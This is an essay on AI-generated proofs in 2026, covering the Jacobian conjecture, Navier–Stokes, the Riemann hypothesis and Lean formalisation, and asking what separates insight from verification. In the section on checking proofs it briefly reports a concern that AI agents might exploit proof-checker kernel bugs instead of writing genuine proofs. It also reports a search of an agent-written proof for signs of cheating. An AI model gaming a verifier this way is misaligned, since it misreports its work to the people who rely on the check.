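Przemek Chojecki, working with GPT-5.4, used a similar method to answer another Erdős question. Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky observed that the method also works for polynomials over finite fields and for permutations.

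People and models both contributed to these extensions. A separate run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved the result about infinite chains. For the short proof about the primes, people supplied the chain and suggested the key estimates, and the model helped with the rest. The authors wrote and reviewed the final versions of all the proofs.

Problem 1196 is the clearest case of insight among these results. Its solution has a short explanation that needs little specialist knowledge, and the method has solved several older problems. The method doesn't apply to one of Erdős's remaining questions, about sets of real numbers that are only approximately primitive, because real numbers have no obvious counterpart to the chains of divisors.

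### The Jacobian conjecture

Ott-Heinrich Keller, who had made the conjecture about cubes filling space, proposed the Jacobian conjecture in 1939. It concerns maps that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length, where each output is a polynomial in the inputs. You can arrange the derivatives of every output with respect to every input in a square table and calculate its determinant. If the determinant is nonzero at a point, you can undo the map near that point. Keller conjectured that if the determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes the whole map.

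For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has Jacobian determinant 1 everywhere. The map from (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

*Brute intelligence*, by benn, recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. Checking a counterexample takes two calculations. The first is to compute the map's Jacobian determinant and confirm that every term except the constant cancels. The second is to confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. Every counterexample must have such a pair of points, because mathematicians proved long ago that a polynomial map without one has a polynomial inverse.

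For example, if you keep only remainders on division by 3, the map from x to x − x³ has derivative 1 − 3x², which equals 1 because 3 counts as zero. But the map sends 0, 1 and 2 all to 0. Mathematicians had long known that the conjecture fails in this kind of arithmetic, and why. With ordinary complex numbers, 3 is not zero and the varying terms don't disappear this way, so they have to cancel one another through the way the polynomials are combined.

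Tao wrote on his blog that the counterexample "appears like a massive miracle". According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he apparently also tried in the same post to make it feel less miraculous, and judged that brute force was "highly unlikely" to have found it. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) suggests that the model combined a kind of learned intuition with extensive computational search.

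Checking the cancellation shows that the conjecture is false, but not why such a map should exist. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but this takes no understanding of the original, so it is weak evidence of reuse. An explanation would let people say which other maps fail, or build a new counterexample from scratch. Until someone has an explanation, the Jacobian counterexample is closest to verification only. Its proof is as easy to check as the one for problem 1196, so ease of checking can't be what makes a result illuminating.

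### Gowers on examples and "nose"

On 1 August OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which contains solutions to ten problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade. One solution concerns the limit on the Cohn–Elkies bound for sphere packing. Another constructs the first known group that isn't sofic, meaning that permutations of finite sets can't approximate it arbitrarily closely. A third proves that the number of points needed to force a one-colour triangle grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours. OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

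A few days later, Gowers (2026) asked in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* why nearly all the most famous results from language models had been examples or counterexamples. He doubts that models are especially good at proving statements of the form "there is an object such that", because mathematicians look for such objects in almost every proof, for instance when they need an intermediate property that links what they know to what they want to prove.

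Gowers suggests that two other advantages explain the pattern. Models can draw on a great deal of mathematics, and they work fast enough to make many failed attempts. They should therefore do well when the best method is to try many ideas, none especially new, until one works. He finds some support for this in the reactions of experts, who are amazed at first, then realise that a suitable specialist could have found the argument with a small hint.

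In the companion paper on unit distances, Gowers had already proposed measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the unit distance proof, a few hints would get an expert much of the way. These might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to let the degree of the fields grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about distinct distances, which brought surprising new tools into geometry, would need a much longer list of hints.

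Trying many ideas works better for some ways of finding an example than for others. A model can run through standard examples or pick an object at random. It is harder to start with an almost unspecified object and add requirements as the proof requires them, or to repair a failed guess repeatedly. Both involve judging at each stage whether you are getting closer, an ability Gowers calls a "nose".

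The value of narrowing the options at each step grows quickly with the depth of the search. If there are ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 paths. Someone who can always narrow the ten to two has only about a million paths to explore.

Gowers thought that models did not yet have this ability to the same extent as people. When he discussed open problems with ChatGPT, it often told him that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. He gave two reasons why more training might not fix this. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, and a model that has the resources to explore dead ends has little incentive to avoid them. But he expected rapid improvement and thought models might acquire the ability within a year or two.

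### Results since August

In October, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), about two standard problems in computer science. 3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and simple methods take about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and standard methods take about n³ steps. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and had used this to argue that many other problems are hard.

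Both assumptions are false. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. The practical gain is negligible, since even for a billion numbers n² is less than 2% larger than n^1.9992. But the arguments that relied on the old exponents no longer show that the other problems are hard. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Their work has begun to make the proof easier to understand, but it is too early to judge the proof by how much other mathematicians reuse it.

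This result fits Gowers's pattern, because an algorithm is an object one can search for, and few people expected these to exist. Other results fit it less well. Problem 1196 was already an exception in April, because its proof covers every primitive set of large numbers. OpenAI's October theorem about the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture covers a whole class of elliptic curves, and the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, is about infinitely many zeros. By then, counterexamples no longer made up nearly all of the most famous results.

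It is harder to tell whether models have learned to judge which approaches are promising. A model could prove a general theorem through good judgement or by trying a huge number of approaches until one works, and the finished proof would look the same. To tell the difference, you would need to know how many attempts the model made and how early it abandoned the bad ones. Gowers proposes testing weaker models that have had limited access to the mathematical literature, to see what kinds of problems they can solve.

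*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) comes close to such a test for unit distances. It describes a multi-agent system, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, that arrived at the central idea of OpenAI's construction after 15 rounds of exploration. After each round, the system recorded partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used this record to choose what to try next. The idea therefore didn't come from a single lucky attempt by one model. But the researchers ran the system after OpenAI's announcement, when they already knew that a language model could solve the problem. Without that knowledge, they would have had much less reason to choose this problem or to continue for 15 rounds.

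## Machine-written proofs too long to read: Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The unit-distance proof was short enough for experts to read, simplify and reuse within days. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled two Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. The proofs became public before anyone had read them in full. Both came with Lean code, so mathematicians could be confident of the answers before anyone could explain them.

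### Can a smooth flow break down?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. If u is the velocity at each point and p is the pressure, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f and ∇ · u = 0

The term (u · ∇)u appears because a fluid carries its own motion along with it. The term ν∇²u represents friction between neighbouring parts of the fluid, and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the flow must stay smooth forever if the starting velocity and the force both vary smoothly, or whether the velocity can become infinite after a finite time, which they call blow-up.

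A quantity y that changes at the rate y² − y can either decay or become infinite, depending on where it starts. The y² term stands for motion that amplifies itself, and −y stands for friction. If y starts at 0.5, it decays toward zero, but if it starts at 2, it becomes infinite at time log 2, or about 0.69. Blow-up is harder in a fluid because the energy is limited, so the speed can become infinite only in a region that shrinks to nothing, and friction is strongest when the velocity varies over short distances.

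On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can happen. Gamburd reports that about 10,000 AI agents produced the 166-page text and its 616,000 lines of Lean in 88 hours. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). When Gamburd wrote, soon after the announcement, nobody had publicly said they had read the whole proof.

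OpenAI had told the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that the proof was for a fluid acted on by a smooth outside force. The prize rules allow such a force, but this leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without one.

The strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing, by hand, flows that blow up in simpler equations for ideal (frictionless) fluids. They build a flow by repeating one gluing step infinitely many times. In August, Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge took this work much further with help from AI.

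They had Lean proofs of the three results they made public, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Buckmaster held back a fourth, about fluids with weaker friction, because Lean had not finished checking it. The blog describes this as a new use for Lean, as a time stamp that lets mathematicians claim a theorem before writing an explanation.

Buckmaster explained the main ideas of the August work to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call, so it passes the test of a short explanation, at least for a listener as expert as Tao. Both projects used AI and Lean, so neither tool can be the reason one proof was easier to explain. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for a year and knew which ideas mattered. The agents finished in under four days, too fast for anyone to follow. But their proof grew out of the same programme, so someone who reads it may well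 be able to explain it too.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when the complex number s has real part above 1, and mathematicians extend it to every other s except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

The zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. The number of primes up to x is close to li(x), the integral of 1/log t from 0 to x. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference is less than √x log x/(8π) for every x ≥ 2,657. There are 78,498 primes up to a million and li(x) is about 78,628, so the difference is about 130, well below the limit of about 550. Computers had confirmed agreement like this for far larger x, but such checks can be weak evidence, since the Mertens conjecture also held for every number tested and was later disproved.

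Alpöge released his proof on 20 November 2026. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which gives similar control over the primes in a sequence such as 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on. The proof is valuable even without an explanation, because mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). These theorems now hold without that assumption.

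The proof came as a surprise. In October, OpenAI had released work on a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Tao called that work the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years, and thought at the time that people working with AI might prove the full hypothesis by 2050.

By Alpöge's account, he chose the direction and Claude did most of the work at the end. He wanted to combine two ideas that had already worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to a situation that resembled it. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). Alpöge says he has little command of some of the theory in the final argument. He works for the company that makes Claude, but he is also best placed to know what he contributed.

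### The main idea

Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the late 1960s while working on a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. For elliptic curves, this counterpart is the rule that N_p, the number of points modulo p, differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p.

Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, unless it is zero everywhere. So if the polynomial has degree 1,000 and each solution is a zero repeated 10 times, there are at most 100 solutions. Without the repeats, the limit would be 1,000.

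To confirm that a zero is repeated, you differentiate the polynomial and check that the result is zero there too. You can't differentiate whole numbers, so it is hard to find an equivalent for the primes. Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts, which turn one automorphic form into another. Automorphic forms include the modular forms in Viazovska's proof. Each lift in a chain imitates extra repetition. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to a million needs about 1,000 lifts.

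The sum is a weighted count of primes and their powers. A zero off Riemann's line would make such sums swing too far above and below their expected size, so a tight enough upper limit on them can rule out such a zero. Rubinstein's draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), deduces the hypothesis from such a limit and two other estimates.

This outline takes only a few minutes to explain, but it doesn't show why a long chain of theta lifts gives a tight enough limit, which is the hardest part.

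### What the checks establish

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year and are almost always wrong, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes. This one won acceptance within a day. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard's blog had published a guide for anyone who hears that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it. The guide, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), has four questions, which amount to these:

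1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians think it means?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint announcement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered yes to all four questions. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, and people review additions to it.

Computers can answer the last three questions. Dozens of people compiled the code. To check that the code proved the right statement, volunteers wrote a separate file that states only the Riemann hypothesis and relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement.

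The validity of a Lean proof depends on the kernel, a small program that checks each step. Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, on the day of the release, that Lean's own kernel had accepted all 175,187 files. nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, accepted the full exported proof in less than 28 minutes. The theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code to run their checks, but others ran their own, and Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone can repeat his checks.

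Several kernels are better than one because kernels can have bugs. AI models found a number of them in 2026, and people began to worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an agent do this unless someone told it to. He responded by having Claude write a new kernel, con-leche, along with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains that this proof assumes set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so the new guarantee is not entirely independent of the old one. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could also cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate it into another language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

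### Reading the statement

A person has to answer the first question. Xena gives an example of how easily a statement can go wrong. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by writing that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, but nobody will be able to prove it. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because a valid proof of it can look like a proof of the intended theorem.

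Fortunately, people had stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean before anyone could prove it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the two did so for Mathlib. In their version, every zero s of the zeta function has real part 1/2 unless s is a negative even number or 1.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines what happens if you remove each condition. Without the condition about even numbers, s = −2 is a counterexample. Loeffler's first version left out the condition that s is not 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere. If the arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to Riemann's question. Someone had to check the value, which is about −0.977, to know that the condition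 makes no difference.

Alpöge's release adds its own statements about Dirichlet L-functions, so people had to read those afresh. One of them applies only where the real part of s is strictly between 0 and 1. It needs the lower limit because the series over odd numbers alone, 1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + …, equals (1 − 2^(−s))ζ(s), and the first factor is zero at about s = 9.06i, where the real part is 0. The statement would be false if it covered that point.

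All the statements together take about twenty lines, so a number theorist who knows Lean can read them in one sitting. But stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem, takes more than 10,000 lines because Mathlib lacks some of the definitions.

People also need to check that the Lean code covers the paper's main theorem. OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 papers, and Xena reports that the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the main result. One paper presents a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but someone who knew only that the paper "came with Lean" could easily be misled.

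### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The proof that Alpöge released has about 17 million lines. He also had Claude write a version in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it "slop". It opened by explaining that a number different from 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2. Alpöge said that he had produced it to amuse himself and that he might have built many poor choices into the argument. He expected much shorter proofs to follow soon.

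Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The next day, Rubinstein's checks confirmed that the new version proves the same five theorems. The two proofs use different releases of Mathlib, and Sutherland had not formally checked that the underlying definitions are equivalent, although the main ones match.

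Most of the original length therefore had nothing to do with the theorem's difficulty. The new version is about as long as the Lean proof of Viazovska's theorem in dimension 8, so a formal proof of this size can have a readable argument behind it. But a line count is only a rough guide, because when Sernau's team also published an edition meant for readers, making the proof easier to read made it four times as long, at about 300,000 lines.

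Rubinstein's guide is a better measure of how far people had got in understanding the proof. He wrote it with the help of three AI systems, in the style of classical number theory, and by 22 November it had reached 265 pages. It works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof relies on. Lean has checked the proof as a whole, but the guide only reduces the upper limit at the centre of the argument to 13 hypotheses in classical terms, and proves none of them outright.

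On 1 December Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, gave a talk about the proof to hundreds of mathematicians. The crowd barely fit in the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Many people clearly wanted to understand the proof. About a week earlier, Buzzard had said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

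In early December the proof had still only been verified. People could state its main idea but not explain why it works, and two weeks after its release it was too early to fairly test whether people could reuse its ideas.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

AI agents have also formalised theorems that people had already proved. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and he published a corrected proof in 1995.

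In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a complete proof in Lean. Anthropic reports that the proof has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Tianyi Peng, who led the project, gave the agents only occasional instructions, such as asking them to finish a particular theorem soon.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped cooperating. Peng then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform his group at Columbia University had helped build. It maps which theorems depend on which others, so each agent can see what to prove next. It also describes every theorem in ordinary language, which helps agents find and reuse one another's work.

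Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalise the same theorem. His own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check Anthropic's code, so he borrowed one with 96 processor cores. He also looked for signs of cheating and found none.

He said the project had told mathematicians nothing new about Fermat's theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had already put the chance that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%, and that he said the formal version "just faithfully follows the early literature on the proof and adds nothing". But he was impressed that agents could now formalise thousands of pages so quickly. He expects mathematicians to start formalising new research as they produce it.

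Buzzard's own project has aims that the agents' proof doesn't meet. He promised to add the underlying number theory to Mathlib and to write a guide that lets people explore a modern version of the proof. The agents followed an exposition from 1995, and none of their 13 million lines can go into Mathlib as they stand. Mathlib requires human review, and its reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code and already have about 3,000 open submissions.

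### The finite simple groups

AI has also produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof is far longer than Wiles's. A group is a collection of symmetries that you can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. Every finite group breaks down into finite simple groups, much as every whole number breaks down into primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups. All but 26, called the sporadic groups, belong to a few infinite families.

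Many mathematicians wrote the roughly 15,000-page human proof over several decades. By November 2026 the company Axiom Math had announced a formally verified proof of the theorem. According to Xena, the file containing the formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean code.

Checking the statement is harder here than for the Riemann hypothesis. Xena estimates that a reader would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who had checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

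This is good evidence against some mistakes but not others. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, that group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were too loose and let in extra groups, every finite simple group could still be on the list. The theorem would then be weaker than the one people wanted, and proving it would not reveal the mistake.

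In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven mathematicians who work with Lean, including Avigad and Buzzard, say they would like to see a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics. But they worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, which they fear would do lasting damage.

### A break, or a delay?

Gamburd thinks the Navier–Stokes proof marks a break in mathematical history. He argues that for three centuries mathematicians understood the proofs they certified, apart from a few disputed cases. He expects AI systems to produce proofs that nobody could follow in a lifetime, because training rewards any proof the checker accepts, whether or not people can read it.

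Human checking of proofs was never fully reliable. Specialists relied for decades on Noel Baker's flawed proof, and the referees of Hales's proof gave up before they could certify it. Gamburd is right that a checker's verdict gives an AI system no reason to write clearly. But people can ask for a clearer or shorter proof, and Sernau's team got a much shorter one in five days.

There is also a recent case in which understanding came soon after the result. In the summer of 2026, Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but it made progress on a related question about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product. Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* reports that Youness Lamzouri, a number theorist at the University of Lorraine, then confirmed the result by a different, more intuitive method and went further. Three weeks after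 the announcement, he explained it to mathematicians from other fields in a talk, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*. Those two thirds are zeros that have real part 1/2 and are not repeated.

Lamzouri compared Claude to big machines digging up treasure at an archaeological site. People usually dig carefully, he said, because they also want to know how the treasure got there. He could do the careful digging afterwards because he already knew there was something to find. The proof of the full hypothesis has since superseded the part of the result about where the zeros lie, but the more intuitive method may still be useful.

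The Riemann proof is much larger, so understanding it may take much longer. One advantage is that it draws on theories that people built and already understand. Gamburd describes a test, proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak, in which a machine with no access to such theories would have to settle a deep conjecture of Ramanujan's from its statement alone. Sarnak expects the machine to fail, because the known proof depends on abstract theories that mathematicians developed over many years. Claude's success doesn't contradict him, since Claude had learned from the literature.

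A shorter proof won't necessarily bring understanding. The four-colour proof became much shorter in 1996, but nobody can yet say why its list of configurations works. Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for digesting it. He hopes each result will eventually be "given its right proof rather than its first proof". For the Riemann hypothesis, the 13 unproved statements in Rubinstein's guide are a natural place to start.

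## What separated insight from verification and noise

By December 2026, specialists could explain in a few minutes why the conjecture in Erdős problem 1196 is true, but nobody could do the same for the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems had found correct proofs of both, so correctness can't account for the difference.

The table below compares 21 cases. The last column shows which of the three tests of insight each case has passed: explanation, reuse and prediction. Cases that passed the most tests come first. Reusing a program doesn't count towards the reuse test. Some entries are matters of judgement, and for Graffiti and the Ramanujan Machine the results vary by conjecture.

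The amounts of computation and output differ enormously across these projects. Oceanographers used EDSAC 2 by day, and Swinnerton-Dyer arrived in the evening with punch cards that kept it counting solutions all night (Buzzard 2024). Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture came with 250 pages of notes and three gigabytes of code and data (Math Scholar, *AI system finds counterexamples to graph theory conjectures*, 2021). Gamburd reports that OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens, each roughly three quarters of a word, while working on the Navier–Stokes problem.

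| Case | Who chose the question | Computation | Output | Check | What people did next | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Cohn and Elkies | Numerical optimisation | A near-exact bound and some simple fractions | Proof | Found the exact function | Explanation, reuse, prediction |
| Unit distances | Erdős | An internal OpenAI model | A readable proof | Expert readers | Shortened it and disproved another conjecture | Explanation, reuse, prediction |
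| Problem 1196 | Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi | GPT-5.4 Pro | A short proof | Expert readers | Built a general method | Explanation, reuse |
| Formula for π | Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe | A PSLQ search | One line | Calculus | Found similar formulas | Explanation, reuse |
| Knots | Davies and colleagues | A neural network | Three important inputs | Held-out knots, then proof | Found the slope and proved a theorem | Explanation, reuse |
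| Doubly saturated graphs | Grinstead and Roberts | A SAT solver and ChatGPT | A rule fitted to nine graphs | Lean | Proposed a second rule | Explanation, prediction |
| Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer | Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer | Nights on EDSAC 2 | Tables of point counts | Curves of known rank | Proved part of it | Reuse, prediction |
| Murmurations | Nobody | Averages over many curves | Plots of waves | More data, proof for related families | Found them in other families | Reuse, prediction |
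| Four colours | Guthrie | 1,200 hours | Over 1,400 configurations | People, other programs, a proof assistant | Found faster ways to colour graphs | Reuse |
| Kepler conjecture | Kepler | 5,000 processor hours to recheck one part | 250 pages and 3 gigabytes | Referees, then proof assistants | Rebuilt the proof and settled two more conjectures | Reuse |
| Cap sets | Mathematicians | A million model calls | Short programs | Automatic score | Used a symmetry to search again | Reuse |
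| Graffiti | The program, with Fajtlowicz's invariants | 1980s computers | Inequalities | Counterexample searches and proofs | Wrote about 80 papers | Varies |
| Ramanujan Machine | The program | Large tables of values | Dozens of formulas | Matching digits, some proofs | Linked many formulas for π | Varies |
| Mertens conjecture | Stieltjes and Mertens | By hand, later by computer to 10^16 | A table of totals | Each entry | Disproved it | None |
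| Robbins problem | Robbins | Eight days | About a dozen steps | Reading by hand | Reworked the proof | None |
| Pythagorean triples | Graham | 35,000 processor hours | Almost 200 terabytes | A checking program | Reused the solving technique | None |
| AM | The program | A 1970s computer | Concepts, mostly known | Lenat's judgement | Studied why it stalled | None |
| 50,000-step function | Mathematicians | Thousands of model calls | A step function | Exact calculation | Nothing so far | None |
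| Jacobian conjecture | Keller | Claude Fable | One polynomial map | Two calculations | Looked for an explanation | None yet |
| Navier–Stokes | Clay Mathematics Institute | 10,000 agents for 88 hours | 166 pages and 616,000 lines | Lean | Began reviewing it | None yet |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann | Claude, guided by Alpöge | 17 million lines, cut to 76,000 | Lean and other kernels | Shortened it and started a guide | None yet |

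### Computation, length and a question in advance

The amount of computation explains very little of the difference between insight and verification or noise. A search with PSLQ found the formula for π, while 35,000 processor hours on Pythagorean triples produced no idea that anyone could use. Two recent AI projects show the same pattern. In August, Claude raised the proven share of the zeta function's zeros on Riemann's line from about 42% to more than 66%. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that Claude generated over 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 subagents and wrote some 31 million tokens. Within weeks, Youness Lamzouri had a more intuitive proof. The Navier–Stokes agents worked on a harder problem and wrote about 4,000 times as many tokens, but their proof had no comparable explanation.

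Short outputs do better on the tests on average, partly because one test requires a short explanation. But the Robbins proof and the Jacobian counterexample are among the shortest in the table, and neither explains its result. Whether people can shorten an output, as they did with the Riemann proof, is more useful to know than its original length.

Insight doesn't require a question posed in advance either. Nobody had asked about murmurations, which the Institute for Advanced Study describes as "completely unexpected". Graham's question about Pythagorean triples was precise, but the answer gave no insight. A question does help prevent noise, though. AM and the Ramanujan Machine picked their own targets, and much of what they found was already known or followed easily from old theory.

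### Visible structure and a check that can fail

In every case in the table that met the explanation criterion, someone could see a regularity in the output and ask about it. Cohn and Miller saw simple fractions in the magic functions, and ChatGPT detected that its nine graphs all had 6t − 11 vertices. This pattern could be hindsight, since people are more likely to call a structure visible once it has led to an explanation. Jordan Ellenberg saw nothing special in AlphaEvolve's 50 lines about permutations until he noticed how much they shrink for powers of 2. To use visible structure as a predictor, someone would have to write down the regularity before knowing whether it matters.

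Visible structure is not enough without a check that has a realistic chance of failing. The Mertens conjecture lacked such a check. Its totals stayed below √x in every case that anyone computed, but the conjecture is false. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer used curves whose ranks they already knew, so a wrong guess would have shown up. The knot theorists looked for counterexamples to their first conjecture and found them, which led them to the correct theorem.

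The check doesn't have to be a proof. Mathematicians have learned a great deal from the general Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and the murmuration conjecture for elliptic curves, though both are still open. A result can also be certain without supplying an idea, as with Pythagorean triples. A check protects people from believing they understand something false, as they did for decades with Noel Baker's theorem.

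### Existing theory and willing people

A result is easier to understand if it fits into a theory people already have. Number theorists could simplify the unit-distance proof within days because they had known for decades how to build the fields it uses. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis calls results that would follow from connecting ideas already in print "Overhang". Bessis expects language models to find many of these connections, because a mathematician reads perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions. The familiar parts of such proofs help people understand them.

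Existing theory helps mathematicians understand a new result faster, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Jacobian conjecture is the best evidence that it is not sufficient. Mathematicians had studied polynomial maps for generations, but *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that when the counterexample appeared, they could check it but had no explanation for it. The Riemann hypothesis had even more theory around it. The random chains that solve problem 1196, by contrast, need very little theory.

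Someone also has to work through a proof and make it understandable to others. Bessis announced his best theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof, hoping that a younger mathematician would. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's incentive to write it up. He expects the same to happen with machine proofs, and argues that after Math, Inc. formalised Viazovska's theorems, nobody could earn credit for cleaning up the code.

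He was too pessimistic about that case, because Hariharan and colleagues carried on with the cleaning. But they had already spent two years on the project, and few of the several hundred results that OpenAI released in October will have a team like that ready to work on them. Bryna Kra, whom Gamburd quotes, says machines are producing solutions "faster than the mathematical community can read them". If so, which results anyone understands will increasingly depend on what people have time to study.

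Motivation alone is not enough to produce insight. Able graph theorists have worked on the four-colour theorem for half a century, and they still can't say why the list of configurations works. Haken was less interested in the answer than they were. He told the 1978 congress that he "could perfectly live without knowing this", and thought the problem mattered mainly as a challenge to develop better methods.

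Three conditions look necessary for a reliable explanation: a structure people can see, a check that could have failed, and someone willing to work on the result. The Mertens conjecture had no such check. For Pythagorean triples, nobody has found a structure that explains the limit. Every case that clearly met all three conditions passed at least one test, but the cap sets passed only one, so the conditions don't guarantee a full explanation.

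### How far the record can predict

These conditions come from cases whose outcomes were already known. Seven yes-or-no factors can combine in 128 ways, and 21 cases cover only a few of them, so another set of conditions might fit equally well. The test would be to apply the conditions to new results before their outcomes are known.

The cases are also mostly famous, which biases any estimate of how often machines produce insight. Suppose 100 of 1,000 machine results contain a useful idea. If half of those become famous, but only 5% of the others do, there will be 50 famous results with a useful idea and 45 without. Someone who studied only the famous results would conclude that more than half of all machine results contain a useful idea, when only 10% do.

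The AI cases show signs of this bias. When OpenAI released its ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown said that "we did try other major problems without success" (quoted by Zvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The same month, Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, warned in *Large Language Models in Math* that impressive examples obscure a low success rate on problems that people have reason to think are hard. He often needs "a good formula for X" and finds that models are worse at producing one than at proving or disproving a given statement. He estimated that models sped up his research by no more than about 15%.

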